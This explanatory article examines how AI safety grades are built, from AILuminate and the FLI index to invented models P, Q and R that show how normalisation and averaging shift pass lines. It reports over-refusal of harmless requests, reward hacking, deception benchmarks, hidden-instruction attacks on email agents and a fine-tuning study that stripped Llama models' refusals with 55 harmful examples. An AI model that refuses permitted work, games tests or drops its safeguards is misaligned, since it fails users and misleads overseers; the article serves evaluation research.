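# Aggregate safety grades for AI models: how they are built, where the pass line falls, and when they mislead

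## What a safety grade is and who issues one

A safety grade is a letter, word or band that gives the overall result of a safety assessment of an AI model, a product that contains one, or the company behind it. Most of these models are large language models, which are programs that have learned from large amounts of text to respond to whatever a user types. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that the company Anthropic released in 2024, the grade "Very Good". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives Anthropic a C+. The two grades have little in common, and a reader who sees one in a news story or purchasing document usually cannot tell from the grade alone what its issuer assessed.

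### From a prompt to a grade

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how the MLCommons test, AILuminate, produces a grade. Outside suppliers produced 12,000 prompts, the text that a user would type, for the official test. There are 1,000 for each of twelve hazard categories, such as violent crime, self-harm, privacy and defamation. Some prompts ask for forbidden help outright. Others add a simple pretext, such as the claim that the user is an AI safety researcher. Software sends every prompt to the system and records the response.

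An evaluator, which can be a model or a person, then decides whether each response breaks the rules of the test. A response may describe a violent crime, for instance, but may not enable, encourage or endorse one. In AILuminate, the evaluator is a group of language models, and human raters check a small percentage of the verdicts. A system's violation rate is the share of test prompts to which it gives a forbidden response, so 240 forbidden responses to 12,000 prompts make a rate of 2%. MLCommons compares this rate with that of a reference system, the system or mix of systems against which it grades the others, and turns the result into one of five grades from Poor to Excellent. A grade boundary is the score at which one grade ends and the next begins.

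AILuminate uses one kind of measurement. Other issuers combine several kinds into a composite score before setting any boundaries. Suppose an issuer tests three models, P, Q and R. It measures their violation rates and their attack success rates, which are the share of deliberate attempts to defeat a model's safeguards that succeed. Safeguards are the training, filters and access limits that developers use to stop a model from causing harm. The issuer does not measure over-refusal, or how often a model declines harmless requests, which is shown in the last row.

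| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 2% | 6% | 0.5% |
| Attack success rate | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Over-refusal | 4% | 3% | 40% |

The issuer weights its two measurements equally, so the composite score is their average. P scores 16, Q scores 8 and R scores 2.75, where lower is better. A score below 10 earns an A, and a score from 10 to 20 earns a B. The pass line, or lowest passing grade, is B, so all three models pass. Q gets a better grade than P, although Q gives forbidden answers three times as often when nobody is trying to trick it. R also gets an A, and a buyer can't tell from the grade that R refuses two in five harmless requests.

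Some issuers grade safety without sending prompts to a model. For the AI Safety Index, seven experts each read a file of evidence on every company and give it letter grades based on their own judgement of its conduct. The Future of Life Institute then averages the grades.

### Model, system, company, document

The narrowest thing that anyone grades is a bare model, which MLCommons defines as a standalone model in its default configuration, with no outside software to screen prompts or responses. Most people only use systems, which combine one or more models with filters, standing instructions from the operator and other moderation. MLCommons treats a change to any part of a system as creating a new one if it affects what happens between prompt and response, so a grade strictly applies to one fixed configuration.

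Filters can change a model's grade. In MLCommons' English results, Mistral Large 24.11, from the French company Mistral, got Fair through an API (the interface through which customers' own software sends prompts) and Good with output moderation, which screens the replies. The smaller Ministral 8B also went from Fair to Good. A firm that sees "Good" next to Mistral's name and installs the model without moderation is running the version graded Fair. Filters also make comparisons between systems in the table less exact. Ghosh and colleagues point out that they reached some systems through APIs, where a developer can add its own safeguards, while whoever installs an open model has to set up its filters.

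The Future of Life Institute (FLI) grades companies on their practices. For the Summer 2026 edition of its index, it gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains. Anthropic came first, with a C+ and a score of 2.66 on the American grade-point scale. That C+ is a grade of Anthropic's practices, not of Claude. Only four of the 37 indicators are models' results on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests. All four are in a domain called Current Harms, alongside indicators on watermarking, user privacy and military contracts, and the overall grade is the average of the six domains. Raising Anthropic's B- in Current Harms to an A would have increased its overall score by about 0.2.

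The other five domains cover topics such as whistleblowing rules, outside testing before release, positions on regulation, and plans for keeping control of systems more capable than people. A company gets credit on one indicator for answering Future of Life Institute's own survey, and on another for endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. Better answers from a company's model would not change its marks on these criteria.

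Press coverage sometimes confuses grades for companies with grades for their products. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) tells buyers that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform, and that the index is more useful for judging vendors than for ranking products. But a picture caption in The Independent's coverage of the previous edition said safety researchers had rated products such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

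Some graders look only at a company's safety framework, the published document that sets out which dangers the company will look for and what it will do if it finds them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks, with totals ranging from 8% to 34%. A framework that matched the best mark any company earned on each criterion would score 54%. One criterion is whether the company uses risk models for all the dangers it has identified and publishes those models; no company got more than half marks. Such criteria don't measure whether a company keeps its commitments or how careful its engineers are. Framework ratings also contribute to company grades. FLI takes the indicators for its Safety Frameworks domain from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates these documents, but its own panel does the scoring.

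### The issuers and their interests

MLCommons is a US nonprofit with 501(c)(6) status, the tax category for business associations. Its paper *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists people from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI as participants in the working group behind AILuminate, alongside universities and civil-society organisations. MLCommons also offered sponsors the option of appearing in the public results. It responds to concerns about conflicts of interest by saying that its directors owe their duties to the organisation, that the tests come out of an open process, and that several outside vendors supply the prompts. This is a reasonable answer about the prompts, but it doesn't address how systems come to be included in the results. One version of the results page names systems from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA that met the requirements for inclusion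 but were left out because the provider either prohibited benchmarking or asked for the omission.

FLI campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technology, and its policy views can directly affect a grade. For example, it gives companies credit for endorsing the superintelligence statement. But it leaves the grading to outside experts, whom it selects for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Grades run from A+ to F. The Center for AI Safety, also a nonprofit and best known for a public statement on AI risk, grades models rather than companies. Its Risk Index combines several benchmark results into one number per model. FLI lists resistance to misuse and honesty under pressure among the things the Center's benchmarks measure.

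RiskRubric grades AI models for corporate security teams. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) describes a one-page report card for each of more than 40 models, with an overall grade from A to F and a sub-rating for each of six "pillars". Each card is based on over 1,000 reliability prompts, over 200 adversarial prompts and a review of the model's documentation. Sima chairs the AI Safety Initiative of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that sells security training and certificate exams. The core ratings are free, and at launch Sima promised full test data to enterprise users.

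Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* is for families and schools. The organisation's Youth AI Safety Institute rates whole products on five levels of risk, from Minimal to Unacceptable. Where possible, it tests them through children's and teenagers' accounts with the protective settings switched on. It gets part of its funding from industry, including makers of some of the products it rates, but says that it alone controls its standards and findings.

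Two newer projects focus on attacks and misbehaviour and publish a result for each test. Gray Swan, a security start-up, runs the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that Gray Swan also provides security services to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and that its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, announced a ranking of safeguards and a minimum standard for models in the press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

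None of these ties shows that an issuer has distorted a result. They are more likely to affect what an issuer chooses to test, long before it reaches a verdict.

### What counts as safety

AILuminate's safety test consists of single exchanges of one prompt and one response. It doesn't cover harms that build up over a long conversation, or the behaviour of agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser. MLCommons is still developing its agent tests. A "Good" from AILuminate therefore doesn't show whether the same model, while sorting a user's email, would obey an instruction that a stranger had hidden in a message.

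Gray Swan does test for that. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, hidden instructions compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, the best result, and an open model from Nvidia 94.3% of the time. On another of the tracker's benchmarks, for reward hacking (exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%. The two Google models are different products, so their results aren't directly comparable, but an issuer that used only the first benchmark would have judged Google's models very differently from one that used only the second.

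A grade depends as much on the skill of the imagined user as on the setting. AILuminate's prompts represent people with bad intentions and at most a basic understanding of how to get round a model's safeguards. Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert who adapted attacks to one particular model would obtain a substantially higher rate of unsafe responses. In an exploratory study for AILuminate, the company PRISM Eval used a program to refine its prompts automatically, and their effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that several models had "Good" or "Very Good" grades, which were valid for ordinary use, but that every model tested did worse under jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards).

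Some issuers grade more than a model's behaviour. Two of RiskRubric's six pillars are transparency, which covers published data sources, training disclosures and licence terms, and reputation, which covers a model's history and improvement over time. Both matter to a security officer, since a secretive supplier is a risk. But including them means that two models with identical behaviour can receive different letters, and a model that has never given a dangerous answer can lose marks for thin documentation. RiskRubric also publishes sub-ratings, which let readers separate these factors from the model's behaviour.

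A category can also leave out risks that its name suggests it covers. AILuminate has a category for specialised advice, which includes medical questions. Under its rules, evaluators accept an answer that carries a suitable disclaimer and do not judge whether the answer is true, so a wrong dosage followed by a recommendation to see a doctor is acceptable.

### Safety by refusal

AILuminate does not measure usefulness, so a system that refused every prompt would have a violation rate of zero and earn the top grade. MLCommons concedes that such a system is possible but believes it would be an outlier. That is probably right, since nobody would buy a system that refuses everything. The more realistic worry is a model like R in the invented example, which refuses a great deal but is still good enough to sell.

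Scale AI's *Fortress* deals with this by reporting two numbers. Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing to AI developers, built the benchmark from over 1,000 dangerous prompts about weapons, political violence and crime. Each has a harmless counterpart on a similar subject, so that a request for a plan to repeat a crime goes with a request for a historical account of it. Experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions for each dangerous prompt, to establish whether a response contains information that a criminal could act on. Three language models answer the questions, and the majority decides. A response that draws two yeses out of five questions has a harm score of 40%, and the mean over all dangerous prompts is the Average Risk Score. The Over-Refusal Score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refuses. Four models from 2024 and 2025 came out like this:

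| Model | Average Risk Score | Over-Refusal Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07 |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42 |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 24.76 | 1.89 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score and refused about one harmless request in five. OpenAI's o3 scored about three points higher on risk but refused harmless requests about a third as often. Which model is better depends on the use, and with a single letter grade, the grader would have made that choice for the reader. Reporting two numbers only helps people who look at both, though, and Scale AI ranks its leaderboard by risk alone and lists the two models as tied for first.

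*ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a Korean extension, also scores risk and over-refusal separately, but it weights each question in the risk score by the severity of the harm it concerns. The risk score is the total weight of the questions answered yes, divided by the total weight of all the questions. If three questions have a weight of 1 and a fourth has a weight of 3, a yes to only the fourth gives 3/6, or 50%, while an unweighted count would give 25%.

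### The case for simple grades

Issuers know that a grade throws information away, and several of them publish the detailed results too. They still want a single grade, mainly because of the people who have to use it. Ghosh and colleagues aim theirs at nontechnical people deciding whether to release a system, buy it or permit its use, who will have to decide with or without a grade. Sima describes companies that lack a standard, where approvals pile up, engineers wait and decisions about risk become guesswork. Few parents will read a technical report before a child opens a homework app. If people would otherwise rely on brand, price or instinct, a crude grade can be a real improvement. This is probably the best argument for grades, though it is weaker for readers with more time and skill to study the detailed results.

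Buyers also need to compare the safety of different AI systems. When MLCommons launched AILuminate, it complained that companies were building AI into their products without any standardised way to evaluate product safety (AIwire, *MLCommons Launches AILuminate Benchmark to Measure Safety of LLMs*, 2024). Most public data on model safety still comes from developers' own tests, as iAfrica notes. When two developers choose their own prompts and evaluators, their results cannot be compared. An outside issuer that gives every system the same prompts makes comparison possible, at least within what it covers.

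The remaining argument is that grades put pressure on companies. In IEEE Spectrum's *Announcing a Benchmark for AI Safety*, leaders of MLCommons cited the management saying that "what gets measured gets improved" and pointed to their own speed tests, on which AI training had become more than 50 times faster. They added that safety, unlike speed, has no single metric that everyone accepts for every use. Kolter hopes that Gray Swan's tracker will start a "race to the top".

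There is some evidence that companies respond to safety grades. Cumming (2025) counts it as a win that five leading companies took part in FLI's survey for the first time (*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). Sabina Nong of FLI said in Scripps News' *AI safety report warns industry is 'structurally unprepared' for rising risks* that more companies were adopting state-of-the-art practices.

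The later record is less encouraging. In the Summer 2026 edition, xAI did not return the survey, and of the eight companies that FLI had also graded in the winter, four received a lower overall letter grade and one a higher one. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the panel's finding that the largest developers, including the best-graded, had weakened key safety commitments. Scores have also dropped on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers compile to rate how much companies disclose. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports average scores of 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The researchers changed their criteria before the 2025 edition, and FLI added two indicators between its editions, so stricter tests may account for part of both declines.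 Public grading does seem able to get companies to answer a questionnaire, but there is little sign so far that it can hold them to commitments that have become burdensome.

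## Putting test results on one scale, and what happens when capability scores are inverted

An issuer that wants one grade from several tests first has to put their results on a common scale. This step, called normalisation, requires the issuer to decide which end of each scale is safe and how much a difference on one test counts relative to a difference on another.

Suppose the invented models P, Q and R have new versions, and the issuer adds a hazardous-capability test. Such a test measures what a model knows or can do in a dangerous field, whether or not it would help a user there. This one is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question.

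| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 2% | 8% | 1% |
| Attack success rate | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| Hazardous-knowledge accuracy | 85% | 35% | 60% |

Model P scores highest on knowledge and resists attacks best. Model Q scores only slightly above chance on knowledge, and two in five attacks on it succeed. Model R behaves very well with ordinary users, but most attacks on it succeed.

### Five ways to convert a result

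In these formulas x is the raw result in percent.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Percentage kept as it is | x |
| Subtraction from the maximum | 100 − x |
| Correction for guessing | 100 × (x − c) / (100 − c), where c is the result of pure guessing |
| Min-max scaling | 100 × (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest), within the tested group |
| Bands | the number of the interval that contains x |

Keeping percentages as they are assumes that a point on one test is worth the same as a point on any other, but the size of a percentage depends on choices that testers make. For example, Gray Swan's best and worst results for hidden instructions, which iAfrica reported as 2.3% and 94.3%, measure how often at least one of 15 attacks succeeds. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, the rates for a single attack would be less than 0.2% and about 17%. The worst model's resistance would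 then be about 6 out of 100 when measured over 15 attacks and 83 when measured over one. Real attacks aren't independent, so this conversion is rough, but the choice of how many attacks to count could easily move an average across a grade boundary.

Some results aren't percentages. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* gives the dollar cost of finding an attack that gets a model to answer most of the dangerous requests in a field. If the search found no such attack, it can give only a minimum cost. An issuer that wants to average this cost with a violation rate first has to make up a maximum cost.

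Subtracting the score from 100 works well for tests that measure how often a model fails. An attack success rate of 10% becomes a resistance score of 90, and the differences between models' scores stay the same. The only assumption is that a lower score on the original test means a safer model.

On the four-choice exam, a model that picks answers at random scores about 25%. Correction for guessing sets that level to zero and leaves full marks at 100. P's 85% becomes (85 − 25) / 75, or 80%, R's 60% becomes 46.7%, and Q's 35% becomes 13.3%. The formula assumes that a model either can identify the correct answer or picks at random among all four options. If a model can rule out one wrong option before guessing, its corrected score overstates how many answers it can identify, and if it refuses some questions, the score understates that number.

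Min-max scaling gives the best model in the group 100 and the worst 0, and places the others by their distance from those two. P, Q and R score 90, 60 and 40 for resistance to attack, which become 100, 40 and 0 after scaling. If the issuer removes R, Q becomes the worst and falls from 40 to 0, although nothing about Q has changed. If the issuer keeps R and adds a model with a resistance of 10, Q rises to 62.5. Using this method means assuming that the tested group covers the range that matters. That may be acceptable for ranking a fixed list of models, but it is a poor basis for a pass line.

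Min-max scaling also stretches small differences. Concordia AI, which monitors models from 15 developers, found in 2025 that scores on WMDP-Chem, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to chemical weapons, varied little between models (*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*). Min-max scaling would spread even those scores from 0 to 100. In the invented example, this stretching moves R above Q. P, Q and R avoid violations 98%, 92% and 99% of the time, which min-max scaling turns into 85.7, 0 and 100. The plain average of the two behavioural tests is 76 for Q and 69.5 for R. After scaling, it is 20 for Q and 50 for R, because a seven-point range in violations now counts as much as a fifty-point range in resistance.

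Bands replace a result with the interval in which it falls. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes five, from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent), with six rules for assigning results to them. Where higher is better, as with accuracy, the boundaries are at 20, 40, 60 and 80%. The boundaries for failure rates are much tighter. A rate below 5% earns a 4, below 10% a 3, below 20% a 2 and below 40% a 1, and anything higher gets a 0. Under these rules P's attack success rate of 10% would earn a 2, while the same result written as 90% resistance would earn a 4. The difference is defensible, because one successful attack in ten is a worrying security record even though nine correct answers in ten is a good exam result. But whoever chooses the rule for a test has already decided part of the grade. Bands also hide differences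 between results. Q's 40% and R's 60% would both get a 0, while a model at 39% would get a 1.

Refusal of unsafe requests has a target range, 85 to 95% by default, and the score falls as the refusal rate moves away from it. With the default range, a model that refuses every unsafe request doesn't get full marks. In head-to-head comparisons, a model's band depends on its quartile in the tested pool, so this rule has the same problem as Q's disappearing 40 points.

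### Reversing a direction and reversing a meaning

On some tests of behaviour a higher score means a safer model, and on others a lower score does, so an issuer has to invert some scores before averaging. MASK, for example, tests whether pressure can make a model give answers that it has reason to think false. On Concordia's platform a higher MASK score means a more honest model, while the Center for AI Safety uses the test in an index on which lower is safer. A resistance score of 90 and an attack success rate of 10% describe the same result, so either direction works as long as everyone keeps track of which one is in use.

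Subtracting a hazardous-capability score from 100 gives a number that rises as the model knows less, so including that number in a safety score makes a less knowledgeable model look safer. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that hazardous-capability tests measure what a model can enable a particular person, or the model itself, to accomplish. It adds that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned (failing to behave as its developers and users intended), and vice versa. Scale AI similarly says that two well-known tests, WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test, measure what a model can do with dual-use knowledge, which has both peaceful and harmful uses, but not how well its safeguards hold up against misuse.

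The effect on the invented models is large:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 − violation rate | 98 | 92 | 99 |
| 100 − attack success rate | 90 | 60 | 40 |
| 100 − knowledge accuracy | 15 | 65 | 40 |
| Average of all three | 67.7 | 72.3 | 59.7 |
| Average without the knowledge test | 94 | 76 | 69.5 |

With a pass line of 70 and all three tests in the average, only Q passes. A buyer who relied on the grade would choose Q, whose safeguards block six in ten attacks, over P, whose safeguards block nine in ten. Without the knowledge test, P passes with the highest grade by a wide margin, Q also passes, and R just misses.

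Better behavior alone could not put P ahead of Q. With no violations and no successful attacks, P would score 71.7, which is a pass but still below Q's score. P would overtake Q, with no change to its safeguards, if its exam accuracy fell from 85% to 70%. Correcting the exam for guessing measures knowledge more accurately but widens the gap, because the composite score still counts knowledge against a model. Q's inverted knowledge score rises from 65 to 86.7 and its average to 79.6, while P's average reaches only 69.3, which still fails.

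A real composite with more components would dilute the effect, but the effect would tend to grow over time because newer models know more. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the Virology Capabilities Test, finds that the most advanced models have surpassed human experts on its tests and are still improving. If an issuer inverted those scores, each generation of models would start from a lower safety score than the one before, however good its safeguards were.

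### The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index

At least one published index contains a component with this ambiguity, though in a much milder form than the example. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* introduced the Risk Index in late 2025. The index averages a model's scores on six tests and ranks models on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. At launch these were the components:

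| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, refusal set | usefulness at answering dual-use biology questions |
| Agent Red Teaming | robustness against jailbreaking |
| Humanity's Last Exam, miscalibration | overconfidence on difficult academic questions |
| MASK | how easily pressure gets a model to give false answers deliberately |
| Machiavelli | strategic deception in text-based scenarios |
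| TextQuests Harm | intentionally harmful actions in text adventure games |

The last five concern how a model behaves, although general ability may influence some of them too. The virology component measures how useful a model is on these questions, and it is harder to interpret because a low score could mean either that the model refuses to answer or that it doesn't know the answers. A higher score on the Center's index means more risk, so the Center adds usefulness to the index, which has the same effect as subtracting it from a safety score.

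The words "refusal set" suggest that the Center is mainly interested in whether models decline to answer. The strongest models have the knowledge, so a low score more likely means they refused. A small or old model is more likely to score low because it lacks the knowledge, but the index would give it the same credit. The effect is modest because each test makes up a sixth of the average. If one model scored 10 on virology out of ignorance and a better-informed one scored 70, the first would gain ten points over the second on the index.

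There is little sign that models ranked well at launch because they knew less. Claude Opus 4.5 had the safest score, 33.6, and it also averaged second place on the Center's two capability rankings, one for text and one for vision. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first on both capability rankings and ninth on risk. So very capable models could do well or badly on the index, which would not be possible if the virology component dominated it.

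The Center tells readers the direction of the scale in brackets after it. But further down the same newsletter, it calls the Risk Index the "risk capabilities index", which sounds like a measure of what models can do. A reader who sees the figure of 33.6 without the note in brackets might take it for a poor mark out of 100. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) also lists the Center's benchmarks among the evidence for its company grades, beside two from Stanford and one called TrustLLM, so the direction of the scale could be lost there too.

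Other issuers report capability separately. Gray Swan (2026) lists tests of chemical and biological capability as one group in its tracker, next to its tests of hidden instructions and reward hacking. Concordia publishes a Capability Score and a Safety Score for each model alongside its own Risk Index. It could therefore report that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety. A reader could not have told from a single risk number whether the models had improved on capability or declined on safety.

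Concordia also identifies a "Risk Pareto Frontier". A model is on it if no other model has both a higher Capability Score and a lower Safety Score. If the exam measures capability and resistance to attack measures safety, Q is off the frontier because R scores higher on the exam and is less resistant to attack. R is on it, and so is P, simply because no model has a higher exam score than P. P would stay there even if it resisted every attack. The frontier is therefore a reasonable list of models to watch, but it would be unfair to treat every model on it as a failure.

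### Multiplying knowledge by attack success

An attacker can get dangerous knowledge out of a model only if the attack works and the model has the knowledge. Multiplying the two scores reflects this because the product is zero when either score is zero, whereas averaging treats each as harmful without the other. Knowledge times attack success rate is 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.085 for P, 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.14 for Q, and 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 for R. Lower is better, so P now ranks ahead of Q.

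P and Q swap places in that order once the knowledge scores are corrected for guessing. The corrected scores are 80%, 13.3% and 46.7%, which give products of 0.08 for P, 0.053 for Q and 0.28 for R. Guessing alone would have earned most of Q's 35% on the exam, so a successful attack on Q yields little.

These products illustrate scaling and are not risk estimates. A product of 0.08 does not mean that an attacker has an 8% chance of success, because the attacks may have involved requests quite unlike the exam questions, and answering an exam question correctly is far from producing a working weapon. The example shows only that R ranks worst under both versions, and that the order of P and Q depends on a technical choice that most readers of a grade would never hear about.

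*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, 2025) uses a measure of this kind. It defines a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" as its accuracy on WMDP-Bio, the biology counterpart of WMDP-Chem, multiplied by the rate at which it complies with dangerous biology requests. A model that guessed every answer and complied with every request would score about 0.25, because the questions have four options. This matters less for the paper's main comparison, between models of different sizes with their safeguards removed. When models comply about equally often, correcting for guessing lowers their scores but doesn't change their order.

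### FAR.AI's figures on chemistry

Another option is to report the two results side by side. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) ask developers to publish every model's dangerous capabilities before any safeguards are added ("pre-mitigation") and its responses to dangerous requests once the safeguards are in place ("post-mitigation"). They found that few companies reported both. For example, Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the finished model, and Anthropic's reports on Claude 3 and 3.5 covered only versions that seldom refused.

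They then tried the approach on four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used the roughly 400 questions of WMDP-Chem, which are mild enough that the models with safeguards almost never refused them. For the second measurement, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests that someone planning a poisoning might type, and kept the 39 that a filtering model classed as unsafe. An automatic evaluator scored the responses.

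| Model | Accuracy on WMDP-Chem | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

These models are long out of date and their figures don't apply to models now on sale, but the pattern is still instructive. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o knew about the same amount of chemistry, so an inverted knowledge test would have given both 25 to 30 points, even though GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with no more than about one in seven. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused about as often as o1 but knew less chemistry, so it would have got 55 points, about twice o1's score. With only 39 requests, small differences mean little, since 10% and 15% are two requests apart. But GPT-4o complied with about twenty requests, too many to attribute to a few odd questions.

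The researchers needed thresholds to turn the figures into advice. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), their summary for a wider audience, uses 60% for accuracy and 20% for compliance. By those thresholds, o1 looks fit for controlled access through an API, provided that OpenAI keeps the model secure. GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards, and the other two models might be safe even with broader access. The researchers call the thresholds arbitrary and say they did not base them on any formal risk assessment. The paper also tries an accuracy threshold of 80%, under which all four models might be suitable for deployment. GPT-4o's compliance would then be a warning about OpenAI's future models rather than a reason to withhold GPT-4o.

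### When a lack of knowledge does make a model safer

The best argument for counting capability is that safeguards can be bypassed or removed. Bowen and colleagues list several ways this happens. Attackers find new jailbreaks. Customers can sometimes undo a model's refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own examples. Thieves or insiders may get hold of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The developer of an open-weight model has already published them, so nobody needs to steal them. Once the safeguards have failed, the model's knowledge limits what an attacker can get from it.

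Bowen and colleagues showed how little effort this takes with Meta's open-weight Llama models. They fine-tuned five of them on just 55 harmful requests with detailed answers, then retested their knowledge and refusals. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of weights.

| Model | WMDP-Chem accuracy, before and after | Refusal of dangerous chemistry requests, before and after |
|---|---|---|
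| Llama 3.2 1B | 22%, 23% | 74%, 8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28%, 29% | 84%, 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54%, 52% | 80%, 8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64%, 64% | 46%, 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66%, 66% | 64%, 21% |

Removing the safeguards sharply reduced refusals but hardly changed what the models knew. Exam scores are nearly the same with or without working safeguards, so the exam cannot measure them, but it does show how much a model knows once they are gone. Without its safeguards, the smallest model will attempt almost any request, but it knows very little chemistry and scores slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The 70B models will attempt most requests and know a good deal more. Someone who had to choose one of these models for public download and was concerned about misuse would have good reason to prefer the smallest, but could not have learned this from its refusal rate before the safeguards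 were removed.

Dombrowski and colleagues found the same in biology, on Llama models from 1B to 405B parameters. Accuracy rose with model size, and so did the product of accuracy and compliance once the researchers had removed the safeguards. The difference between what a model will do as released and what it will do without safeguards, which they call the safety gap, therefore widened as models grew.

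It is less certain how far exam results carry over to practical help. The fine-tuned Llama models scored only 5% to 23% on open-ended versions of the chemistry questions. Bowen and colleagues trust the multiple-choice results more, partly because the automatic evaluator produced some inconsistent figures. They may be right, but multiple-choice scores may also overstate how well a model could explain the whole answer to someone who needed it.

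The strongest form of the defence is called an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it could not do the harm in question even without safeguards. If that is true, strong refusals don't make this model any safer, although Bowen and colleagues would still test them because the developer's next model may depend on them. A more modest version is common in industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, describes it in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Assessors may check whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than one already evaluated, and draw conclusions about relative risk.

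Both arguments concern a specific harm. If the exam tested chemistry, Q's poor result is a reason to worry less about Q and chemical weapons, but it has no bearing on Q's responses about self-harm or fraud. In the average of three inverted scores, the poor exam result offset those responses too.

Capability test results are also weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than that it has one, because they show only what the testers managed to get out of the model. Someone with better prompts or tools may get more. Bowen and colleagues therefore treat such results as lower bounds and advise policymakers to keep a margin of safety. Subtracting a lower bound from 100 gives an upper bound. If Q's true ability is at least 35%, its inverted score should be at most 65, but the composite score uses 65 as if it were a fair estimate.

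Developers' own safety policies generally use capability differently, to determine how strong a model's safeguards have to be. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, compares twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and finds that they share the idea of a capability threshold, a level at which an ability would pose severe risk and require new protective measures. Suppose a rule allows an attack success rate of at most 10% for any model that scores over 50% on the exam. P meets the rule, R fails it by a wide margin, and Q is exempt until a later version scores over 50%. Both numbers would be as open to dispute as FAR.AI's thresholds, and a model that anyone can download would need a different rule, because its safeguards may not last. But P's developer would at least get credit for making the model hard to attack.

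## Combining the parts into one score

Once every result is on one scale, the issuer must choose a rule for combining them. The rule determines compensation, which is how much a good result in one area can make up for a bad one in another. With the knowledge exam excluded, the invented model P scores 98 for avoiding violations and 90 for resisting attacks, Q scores 92 and 60, and R scores 99 and 40. The pass line is 70.

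In the table, a is a model's score for avoiding violations and b is its score for resisting attacks. The last column shows the lowest b that would still let a model pass if its a were 99, like R's.

| Rule | Formula | P | Q | R | Lowest passing b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mean | (a + b) / 2 | 94 | 76 | 69.5 | 41 |
| Weighted mean, 60/40 | 0.6a + 0.4b | 94.8 | 79.2 | 75.4 | 26.5 |
| Geometric mean | √(a × b) | 93.9 | 74.3 | 62.9 | 49.5 |
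| Worst result | the smaller of a and b | 90 | 60 | 40 | 70 |
| Equal mean with a cap | (a + b) / 2, but at most 60 if b is below 50 | 94 | 76 | 60 | 50 |

R fails by half a point on the equal mean, passes comfortably when violations count for 60%, and fails by 30 points when graded on its worst result alone. P passes under every rule, so the choice of rule matters mainly for models with uneven results.

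### How far a strength can offset a weakness

The equal mean adds the scores and divides by their number, so ten points gained on one test cancel ten points lost on another. R's developer could make R pass by eliminating the last 1% of violations, which would raise its score to exactly 70, even though 60% of attacks would still succeed.

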